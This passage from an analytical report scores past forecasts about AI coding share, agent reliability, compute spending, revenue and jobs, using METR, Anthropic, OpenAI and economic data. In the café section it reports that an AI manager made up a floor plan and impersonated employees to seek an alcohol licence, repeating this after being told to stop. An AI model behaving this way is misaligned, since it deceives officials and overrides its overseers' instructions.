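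The deadline set in April passed at the end of October 2026. TechSpot describes internal Meta documents that set a target for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the last quarter of 2025. This doesn't show whether Meta met the target, or how much of the code agents wrote. Still, given the shares at Google and Anthropic by then, AI probably wrote most of the code for a project like this one.

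Zuckerberg's forecast included a stricter condition that the headlines left out. The AI would have to take a goal, run tests and write better code than "the average very good person on the team". Anthropic thought Claude's code was still somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If Anthropic, the leading company for coding, had only reached parity by then, Meta may well have missed this part of the forecast.

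### How much more software

METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster. It published the results in July 2025, after Amodei made his forecast but before its deadline. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

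The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code very well, but it showed that developers can't reliably tell how much AI is helping them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably bigger, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay. As a result, some stayed out of the trial and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

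Anthropic reports far larger gains. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research as one reason. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the median would fall from four to about 2.7, but nobody knows whether they did.

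Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI mostly adds code instead of replacing what people wrote. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as before and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's old total. Some of that 20% is automatically generated code or Claude's work that Anthropic failed to count. But even if Claude's true share were 90%, the rest would still be 0.8 times the old total, which is close to the hypothetical team that kept writing its 1,000 lines while its AI added 9,000.

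Results from ordinary companies are more modest. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at other firms over the same period. Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output and employment didn't change to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, apparently describing the same study, says that reviews took 49% longer and requests for revisions nearly doubled.

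This is the r in the productivity formula, and Anthropic has had the same problem, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta ran into a different problem when it tried to automate experiments on its advertising system. Its staff already had more good ideas than it had computers or users to test them on, so an AI that produced more ideas wouldn't help until its ideas were better than the best ones already waiting.

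### The verdicts

For Amodei's forecast, the answer depends on whose code counts and when. The middle column only records whether the event had happened.

| Whose code | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 | 90% by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | Miss: about 50% in October 2025 | No: more than 80% in May 2026 | Not shown: the May figure is the latest; factor at least 2.3 |
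| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Unclear: perhaps close to 90% | Unclear: its leaders estimated 90% or more | Reached by February 2026, by Amodei's account; factor at most 1.8 |
| Leading labs as a group | Miss: about 50% at Google | No: 75% at Google in April 2026 | Not shown, but likely if Google kept its pace |
| All software | Miss: estimates of 29 to 42% | Unmeasured | Unmeasured, but plausible |

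| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have an AI that is effectively a mid-level engineer | December 2025 | AI could write code at about that level; the wording doesn't settle whether he meant the whole job | Unscoreable |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for Meta's Llama research agents | October 2026 | Meta's targets and other companies' figures point that way | Probably a hit on quantity; doubtful on quality |
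| Krishna, March 2025 (on stage, for comparison) | AI will write 20 to 30% of code, not 90% | None | About right for 2025; far too low for Google by 2026 | Unscoreable |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI will do end-to-end coding in one or two years | February 2028 | A human still steered or contributed to 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026 | Open |

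## Predicted reliability of agents

Several podcast guests gave dates by which agents would be reliable enough to be given a whole job and left alone until the end of the day. Such an agent must rarely make mistakes, or must find and fix its own. An AI that is often wrong can still be useful to an engineer who reviews every change.

### How errors add up

Tao's example of a 20-step proof follows a general rule. If a task has n steps, each goes right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result, then

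Chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds at a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that gets 99.9% right succeeds about 90% of the time. AI researchers call going from 99% to 99.9% adding a "nine" of reliability.

The formula helps explain why reliability is so hard to forecast. The two agents look almost the same in a five-step demonstration, succeeding 95% and 99.5% of the time. But the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), which is about 69 for the first agent and about 690 for the second. Halving the error rate per step, 1 − p, doubles that number, so a forecaster who misjudges the error rate by a fraction of a percent can be far wrong about the length of task an agent can complete.

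The formula does not hold when an agent can repair its errors. If the agent gets a share p of steps right and catches and fixes a share c of its errors, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine errors in ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none.

An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a long task if it can undo them. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scored its own AI forecasts in August, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps. If any error had ended the game, the model would have needed an error rate of about one in 160,000 steps to have even odds of finishing. Its real error rate was surely far higher, but a player who takes a wrong turn can usually walk back. Some mistakes in other tasks, such as booking the wrong non-refundable flight,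 are harder to undo.

The formula also treats errors as independent. In practice, an agent that misreads the request at step 3 may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong result.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. It times skilled people on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the work, and their colleague David Rein discussed it with Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

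In July 2026 Wiblin reported that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. At the faster pace, the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

A 50% horizon sounds more useful than it is. If an agent runs the same small risk of failure in every minute of work, then

Chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. It would take about six more doublings to reach 99% on 16-hour tasks, or two years at the recent pace. The real gap is probably wider. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were around a fifth of the 50% ones, not a third as this formula implies.

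One likely reason is that a model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, at the 50% horizon, a model always completes a third of tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts can therefore raise its success rate only to about 67%. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would raise it to 97%. Redwood Research found that AI completes these tasks for about 3% of what a person would charge, so cost isn't the obstacle.

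By July 2026, METR had too few tasks long enough to find the limits of the best models, so Wiblin could say only that these models often completed work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours. The people METR timed were also new to the code. Someone who worked on it every day might in some cases need as little as a tenth of the time, and the same result would look far less impressive by that standard.

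### Well-specified work

OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded unaided on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, based on work its own researchers had handed to them. The figure for March was 23%, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

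If the typical task took three hours, the formula above gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 hours in October. These horizons are several times shorter than METR's 12 to 24 hours, and they took about seven months to double instead of four. Growth may have been faster than it appears, because researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as agents improve. The horizons may be shorter partly because the two organisations count different people's time. If OpenAI estimated how long its own experienced staff would take, and such people need only a tenth of a newcomer's time, METR's range shrinks to between 1.2 and 2.4 hours and the gap disappears.

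AI did better still on GDPval, an OpenAI test of separate computer tasks from 44 occupations, including estate agents and financial advisers. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, and a human panel might be less generous. Each task also comes with clear instructions, so GDPval doesn't test the part of a job that involves working out what needs doing.

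### Messy work

Wiblin calls work messy when the choices are open-ended and nobody finds out for weeks whether a decision was good. He considers AI's weakness at messy work the strongest argument for long timelines, and in July 2026 he reviewed the best attempts to measure that weakness.

Vending-Bench 2, the most artificial test, is a simulation in which a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine. The best models finished with around $10,000, ten times as much as a year earlier. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000, mainly by haggling suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and stocking only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. Models seldom work out such a strategy. The scores are an imperfect measure of ability because some newer models earn less after training that discourages ruthless tactics.

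The AI Village gives AI models real-world projects. Over one to two years, the models raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Early models were sidetracked by their own hallucinations until people stepped in. Later models stayed on task but spent too long planning.

Andon Labs went furthest by putting AI in charge of two real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an AI called Mona arranged the electricity and broadband, managed two baristas over Slack and usually ordered the coffee and food on time. It also bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café sold $10,378 of coffee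 and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of Andon's San Francisco shop, run by an AI called Luna, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the agent is unreliable, and its mistakes are better evidence. When an agent writes code with a bug, a test usually fails and the agent can try again, but there is no such test for an order of 120 eggs. Even a model that makes few errors of this kind will therefore fix only a small share of them.

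AA-Briefcase, a newer test, sets a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files to sort through. Fable did best, but it completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. Errors add up here as well. If a task had 20 requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 in only 3% of its attempts. Such a model could save an employee a lot of work, but the employee would still have to check everything.

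Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In August, the blog Planned Obsolescence found it unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake. It described organising a wedding for 100 as "very clearly far" off, and attributed this to poor reliability and judgement. In November, Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and even the newest fell short of the standard for an employee.

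Models do worse at messy work than at well-specified work. They are improving at messy work, but Wiblin knows of no common scale that would show whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

### Schulman and Aschenbrenner in 2024

In the May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel estimated that models could work coherently for about five minutes. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, said that "even in one or two years" they would do much more involved tasks, such as a whole coding project in which the model takes a high-level instruction, writes the files, tests them and improves the result. He expected companies to achieve this by training models on longer projects, and he thought better models would also recover from errors more easily.

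Programmers were handing whole projects to AI by December 2025, 19 months after he made the forecast. That is within the forecast's upper limit of two years, but 1.6 times as long as its lower limit of one year. He hedged the example with "you could imagine" but stated the general claim plainly.

Patel asked what would stop such a model from being as good as a human colleague. Schulman expected other weaknesses to remain, perhaps in taste or in handling ambiguity, but couldn't say which would matter most. He gave no deadline for this prediction, although Mona's eggs are a fair example of what he meant. His median estimate for when AI would replace him at his job was "maybe five years", or May 2029.

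A month later Aschenbrenner told Patel to expect something close to a "drop-in remote worker" in 2027 or 2028. People would talk to it on Zoom and Slack, give it a project and get back a draft that it had already tested. He was firmer about programming, saying that with the 2027 model "you just don't need the software engineer". Both forecasts are still open, but an agent that fails more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks is well short of replacing a software engineer.

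Aschenbrenner saw two ways to build agents: keep adding nines of reliability, or teach a model to plan and notice its own mistakes so that it could think usefully for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. GPT-4 could do a little debugging before it got stuck. He guessed that the second method would take "between six months and three years" to work out, and he was right, at least for software. OpenAI released its first reasoning models within months, and by December 2025 users were showing off apps that Claude had built in 10 or 20 hours of independent work.

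### Douglas and Bricken's deadlines

Douglas and Bricken gave more precise forecasts in May 2025, mostly because Patel kept pressing them. Douglas said that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer", which he equated with "a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". Bricken agreed, but expected performance to be uneven across tasks.

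Their prediction was right if a success rate of about 50% is acceptable and a day's work means a newcomer's day. If the 50% horizon was 12 to 24 hours in early July 2026 and had been doubling every four months, it was about 8.5 to 17 hours at their deadline in May, which is at least a full working day. An experienced engineer might do the same work in an hour or two, which is closer to Douglas's second description.

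Douglas and Bricken disagreed about why agents had fallen short. The year before, Douglas had blamed a lack of "nines" of reliability, but he now thought the main problems were a lack of context and difficulty with vague, wide-ranging tasks. Bricken still blamed reliability. It is still unclear who was right, but their shared forecast didn't depend on the answer.

Agents did worse on computer use than on programming. Douglas admitted that they were slightly behind what he had expected a year earlier, but he saw no fundamental difference between the two tasks. He said companies had put more effort into code, which was more valuable and easier to check. Patel wondered whether computer use was instead where language models had been in 2007, with a working demonstration and many years of research still to come.

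Patel asked whether, by May 2026, he could tell an agent to apply three effects in a row to a photo in Photoshop, and Douglas said, "Totally." He gave the same answer when Patel took this to mean that flight booking would be "totally solved". The best OSWorld score in April 2026 was about 80%. If each effect were as hard as an average OSWorld task, an agent would get all three right about half the time (0.8³). That probably makes the Photoshop forecast a hit, since Patel asked only whether an agent could do it. The flight forecast is probably a miss, because few travellers would call booking solved if one attempt in five failed.

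Both guests were more careful about taxes. Douglas thought an agent would be able to click through tax software by May 2026, but not do Patel's taxes "with a high degree of trust". Nothing reported by that date contradicts him. He said agents would "absolutely" fill out receipts reliably for company expense reports by the end of 2026. He also expected them to point out the items they were unsure about, though he thought getting them to do so every time would be tricky. Both forecasts have a few weeks left, but Mona's invented floor plan suggests the second may not come true.

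When Patel asked about the whole job of doing his taxes, from searching his inbox to deciding whether the champagne was a business expense, Douglas said agents would do it if someone at an AI company cared enough to train them for it. Douglas had earlier given the same answer for May, and Patel had objected, "That's not a real prediction." The objection was fair, because if agents still can't do taxes, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough to train them.

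Patel took the answer to mean that models would still need training for each new kind of work. Bricken disagreed, and thought the harder problem was giving an agent access to all of Patel's accounts. The evidence since then mostly favours Patel. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that if the newest agents turned out to work independently, it would be because Anthropic had trained them to, not because their skill at mathematics and code had carried over.

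In his essay that summer, Patel made two predictions of his own. He gave even odds that an AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that one would learn on the job as easily as a person in any office role by 2032. Neither prediction has been resolved yet.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy's forecast was a reaction to the claim that 2025 would be the year of agents. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* quotes Altman, who thought agents "may" join the workforce that year, and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, who promised that ChatGPT would do things like book hotel rooms. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that year, but in one trial it spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu.

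In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel asked Karpathy what about AI agents would take a decade. Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern whom Patel might hire. He said current agents couldn't fill that role because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years, an estimate based on intuition from roughly 15 years in the field.

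He used the word "slop" about 35 minutes after this forecast, while discussing coding models, though people often attach it to the forecast. He had just built nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone with about 8,000 lines of unusual code. The models kept trying to restore a standard component that he had deliberately replaced, and they added safety checks he didn't need. He complained that the industry was pretending the results were amazing when they were "slop". But in the same answer he called the models themselves amazing, and earlier he had said he used coding agents every day.

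Two months later, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. In late December he compared the new tools to alien technology with "no manual", Business Today (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving 80% to agents in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He gave the example of a video analysis dashboard that an agent finished in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026). In March he said on the No Priors podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according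 to Fortune (2026).

A small improvement in an agent's reliability per step can produce such a sudden change. If an agent goes from 99% to 99.7% reliability per step, its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from about 37% to about 74%. A programmer who had avoided the agent would then start relying on it.

Karpathy was much too pessimistic about coding, by a factor of about 60 if he meant "a decade" to cover it. His forecast still stands for the agent he defined. All his later remarks above are about programming, although Wiblin says that he "completely reversed his view". Even for programming, Karpathy advised people to watch the models "like a hawk". He said they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and didn't ask for clarification when they were confused.

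### The verdicts

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Well-specified work | Messy work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman, May 2024 | Models will do much more involved tasks, such as a whole coding project | May 2026 | Passes: whole projects by December 2025 | Not claimed | Hit |
| Schulman, same interview | AI will replace him in his job (median) | May 2029 | 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | Far off | Open |
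| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models will learn to plan and correct themselves over long tasks | June 2027 | Passes: 10 to 20 hours of independent work | Fails so far | Hit for software |
| Aschenbrenner, same interview | Nobody will need the software engineer | December 2027 | Partly there | Fails so far | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, same interview | AI will almost be a drop-in remote worker | December 2028 | Partly there | Fails so far | Open |
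| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Agents will do about a day of a junior engineer's work | May 2026 | Passes, at about 50% reliability | Not claimed | Hit |
| Douglas, same interview | An agent will apply three effects to a chosen photo | May 2026 | Probably passes | Not claimed | Probably a hit |
| Douglas, same interview | Flight booking will be totally solved | May 2026 | About 80% on simple computer tasks | Doubtful | Probably a miss |
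| Douglas, same interview | Agents won't do taxes with a high degree of trust | May 2026 | They can fill in forms | No sign of trusted agents | Hit |
| Douglas, same interview | Agents will reliably fill out expense receipts | December 2026 | Plausible | Untested | Open |
| Douglas, same interview | Agents will flag what they are unsure about | December 2026 | Often failed in early 2026 | Failed at the café | Open |
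| Douglas, same interview | Agents will do the whole tax job if an AI company cares | December 2026 | The condition makes it untestable | The same | Unscoreable |
| Patel, 2025 (an essay, for comparison) | AI will do his business's taxes; AI will learn on the job like a person | 2028; 2032 | Partly there | Fails so far | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents will take about a decade to work like an employee or intern | October 2035 | Coding agents worked within two months | Fails so far | Much too slow for coding; open for the rest |

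## Predicted revenue, computing power and jobs

Customers were spending heavily on AI long before agents could do a whole job unsupervised. A grader can score forecasts about this spending and about employment without deciding what counts as intelligence. The most common problem is that the speaker names a sum without saying what it buys.

### One model, one cluster, one year

People often confuse the cost of a training run, the cost of a cluster and a year's capital spending. The cost of a training run is the cost of the computing used to train one model, usually over a few months. The cost of a cluster, which is a set of linked chips in a data centre, covers all the chips, the building and the power supply. Capital spending covers everything a company builds in a year, including clusters that only serve customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

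Building a training cluster can cost far more than renting it for one training run. In his June 2024 interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner objected that the usual $100 million figure for GPT-4 was only the rental price, and he put the cluster that trained it at about $500 million. "You can't just rent it for three months," he said, because whoever wants the biggest cluster has to build and pay for all of it. At the same ratio, a training run on a $100 billion cluster would cost $20 billion, so two forecasters could give figures that differ fivefold while describing the same machines.

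### Spending on computing

In June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel doubted that anyone could afford models 10,000 to 100,000 times bigger than GPT-4. His guest, Carl Shulman, advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Shulman expected companies to build each larger model only if the last one had earned enough to justify it. He said a $1 billion training run was "absolutely going to happen", since the big technology companies already had research budgets of tens of billions. He thought spending could reach $100 billion if each larger model kept opening new markets.

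He also checked whether the world could make enough chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them. In 2021 Nvidia provided less than 10% of TSMC's revenue, and most of Nvidia's chips weren't for AI. Existing factories could therefore make over ten times as many AI chips by switching from other products. Together with better chips, that would be enough for a $100 billion training run, but a $1 trillion run would need new factories.

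Shulman put Nvidia's revenue at $25 billion a year. A year later, Aschenbrenner put its data-centre revenue alone at $25 billion a quarter.

Shulman cared about spending because it drove so much of the progress. He cited Epoch AI's estimates that training budgets were doubling about every six months, computing power per dollar every two years, and algorithmic efficiency in under a year. Together these make at least 3.5 doublings a year, or an elevenfold increase, and two of those doublings come from spending. But budgets can't keep doubling once they take up a large share of the economy. If $100 billion runs didn't produce AGI, he expected progress to slow to the pace of ordinary economic growth. He therefore thought AGI was much more likely in the next ten years than in any later decade.

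Amodei made a similar forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast two months later. He expected spending on the largest models to rise "by like a factor of 100 or something". He set no deadline, and he was describing what the economy would do if neither safety concerns nor governments slowed it down. A hundredfold rise from $100 million would mean models costing $10 billion.

In November 2024 he told Fridman he guessed that most leading companies were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, "plus or minus a factor of three". He expected them to go to a few billion in 2025, said they "may" pass $10 billion in 2026, and said they probably had ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. He thought all of this would happen.

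Most of this schedule is hard to score. A factor of three either way puts the 2024 figure between about $330 million and $3 billion, so a $3 billion model in 2025 might show rapid growth or none. Companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, and he said only what "may" happen in 2026, which no outcome could prove wrong. The jump from $10 billion to $100 billion in a single year is so large because he switched from the cost of models to the cost of clusters. At GPT-4's ratio of model cost to cluster cost, a $100 billion cluster means a $20 billion model, only double the previous year's figure.

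He was more definite about the clusters, saying that within two to three years they would be big enough to run millions of copies of a model, whether or not the model was very powerful. That period ends in November 2027.

### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Aschenbrenner worked from one trend. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for almost a decade, which is tenfold every two years. He extended it to 2030:

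| Year | Power | Chips, counted as Nvidia H100s | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | About 10 megawatts | 25,000 of an older type | About $500 million |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | 100,000 | Billions |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 1 million | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 10 million | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 100 million | $1 trillion |

These figures cover only training clusters, and he expected companies to need even more chips to serve customers. In his figures, power use rises 10,000-fold from 2022 to 2030, but cost rises 2,000-fold. Electricity would therefore become scarce sooner than money, and the 2030 cluster alone would use over 20% of US electricity production.

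His 2024 figure came true within months, when Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s that September. Late in 2025, Epoch AI, which had been tracking construction by satellite, expected several American data centres to reach a gigawatt in 2026. His 2026 forecast is therefore probably correct, though it doesn't fall due until 31 December. However, a company that builds a gigawatt site may not use all of it for training.

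Patel objected that Zuckerberg had told him energy would hold AI back. Aschenbrenner replied that people had been talking about ten gigawatts six months earlier and had already moved on to bigger plans. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach writes that Aschenbrenner was right that power would become the main constraint, and reports that the wait for the largest gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold out through 2027. But the same shortage makes Aschenbrenner's later dates harder to meet. A company that joins a six-year queue in 2026 gets its turbine in 2032, two years too late for the 100-gigawatt cluster. Dubach also cites S&P Global's estimate that the power data centres draw from the grid grew by 22% in 2025. The largest cluster can grow much faster than that while it is a small part of the total, but not once it needs a fifth of the country's electricity.

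Aschenbrenner also said the industry was "very much on track" for $1 trillion of total AI investment by 2027, but he didn't say whether he meant a running total or a single year. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of roughly $500 billion that year. Not all of it was for AI, but the running total has probably passed $1 trillion if you include Microsoft's spending and the previous year's. If he meant $1 trillion in one year, the forecast is still open.

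### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it earned almost nothing the year before. When sales are growing fast, this figure is far higher than what the company actually received over the past year. If revenue grows smoothly,

Revenue over the past year = R × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

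where R is annualized revenue at the end of the year and g is the factor by which it grew during the year. For tenfold growth, the past year's revenue is only 39% of the annualized figure.

Anthropic grew about that fast for three years. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had gone from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. By the formula, a company with annualized revenue of $10 billion at the end of 2025 would have taken in about $3.9 billion during the year.

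In June 2024 Aschenbrenner had assumed slower growth. He asked Patel to suppose that revenue reached $10 billion by the end of that year and kept doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. Revenue would then be "not actually that far from $100 billion, maybe by 2026". At that rate, it would reach $100 billion after 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, in late August 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, already more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year.

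That is a very good result for a calculation made in conversation, but Aschenbrenner didn't say whose revenue he meant. His next remark was about the big technology companies, so he may have been thinking of one company. If so, the forecast is open until the end of December. One more tenfold year would take Anthropic alone to about $100 billion, but the combined July total for Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't show whether either company was on course. He also spoke of "$100 billion a year". If the two companies' combined revenue had grown fourfold over the previous year, they would have received only about $54 billion in those 12 months. His "maybe" also makes the forecast too tentative to count as a hit.

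Aschenbrenner's account of where the money would come from has held up less well. He imagined Microsoft selling an AI add-on for $100 a month to a third of its 300 million Office subscribers, which would bring in $120 billion a year. Patel thought paying $100 a month was a lot to ask of a third of subscribers. Aschenbrenner answered that it would be worth the price if the add-on saved the average office worker a few hours a month. In Todd's count, most of the revenue went instead to two companies that sell their own models.

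In April 2025 Besiroglu told Patel that he gave "maybe a 40 percent chance" to OpenAI reaching $100 billion in revenue. He said that reaching it wouldn't change his mind much, but that $500 billion would. Erdil pointed out that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. They argued that revenue shows a product is useful, but not that it can replace the people who use it. Besiroglu gave no date, so his 40% forecast can't be given a Brier score.

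### Growth and automation

Erdil and Besiroglu forecast that the economy would grow by 30% a year instead of 3%, doubling in less than three years instead of about 23. They expected this only after AI could stand in for workers generally. Erdil thought that around 2045 AI would be able to do "literally everything" people do remotely. Besiroglu told Patel he would move that date forward by five years or 20%, which makes it about 2040.

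Besiroglu's case for such growth started from the H100, a chip that cost about $30,000 and did roughly as many calculations per second as some estimates give for a human brain. If it ran software as capable as a brain, its owner could earn the equivalent of an American wage, $50,000 to $100,000 a year, and recover the purchase price in four to seven months. The owner could then buy more chips and earn more from those. Besiroglu concluded that the economy might double in about a year.

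Growth hasn't worked this way before because nobody can manufacture workers. Economists estimate how much output rises when a country adds labour or capital, meaning machines and buildings, and Erdil gave the usual figures as 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital. In the simplest model,

Output ∝ labour^0.6 × capital^0.3

Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, doubling labour alone raises it by 52%, and doubling both raises it by 87%. Erdil said that China accumulated capital very quickly but its workforce didn't grow to match. AI would let a country multiply capital and labour at the same time.

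Economists usually object that the slowest part of the economy would hold back the rest. Besiroglu accepted that bottlenecks exist but asked how large they were. Erdil added that if AI automated office work first, former software engineers could move into physical jobs, and output would still rise a lot. He considered regulation the strongest objection, and said it was not unreasonable to put the chance of effective worldwide limits at 10 to 20%.

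Their late dates come from a different estimate. Over ten years, AI had gained a major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, about every three years, and the computing power used in training had grown about a thousandfold between one ability and the next. They thought it could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that growth would lead to only one more major ability, and they thought AI would need several more to do remote work. Shulman had also expected the surge in spending to run out, but he thought it would probably produce AI that could speed up its own development first.

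Growth was nowhere near 30% by late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. The first figure is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, statisticians add it to investment and then subtract it as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

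An economy growing at 3% a year adds 0.3% in about five weeks. But Furman's estimate measures a one-time rise in output during construction, while Erdil and Besiroglu forecast a growth rate that depends on AI replacing workers, so it doesn't count against their forecast. It counts more against anyone who expected the economy to change soon after the models became impressive. Shulman had said why it might not: partial automation can be worth very little until the system is reliable. For example, a self-driving car with ten times a human's accident rate saves the driver's wages but costs more than that in insurance.

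### Entry-level office jobs

In the best-known forecast about jobs, Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then about 4%. He discussed the warning again in television interviews, including one with Anderson Cooper for *60 Minutes* that November. The forecast period runs until May 2030, but the forecast can't be scored because Amodei said only that this could happen.

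Call centres are a good place to look for early signs because the work is mostly conversation, and chatbots have been an alternative to human agents since 2023. Revelio Labs (October 2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, though this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. At the same average rate of decline, employment would take about 35 years to halve. Amodei's forecast was for five years at most, so employment would have to fall much faster to match it.

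Job losses haven't reached every country either. The Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). At the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, employment didn't change noticeably after programmers adopted AI tools.

Erdil had offered Patel an explanation in advance. He said a job is not the single task people imagine, because "nobody gets a job where they're paid to book flights". Even travel agents spend only a small part of their time on it, so a machine that books flights perfectly leaves most of their work untouched. This supports his long timeline better than it supports Besiroglu's hope that wages could stay very high for a while. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who moved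 on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. However, those workers weren't in the much richer, broadly automated economy that Besiroglu was talking about.

### The verdicts

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, June 2023 | Someone will spend $1 billion on a training run | None | Reached by November 2024, by Amodei's estimate | Came true, but unscoreable on timing |
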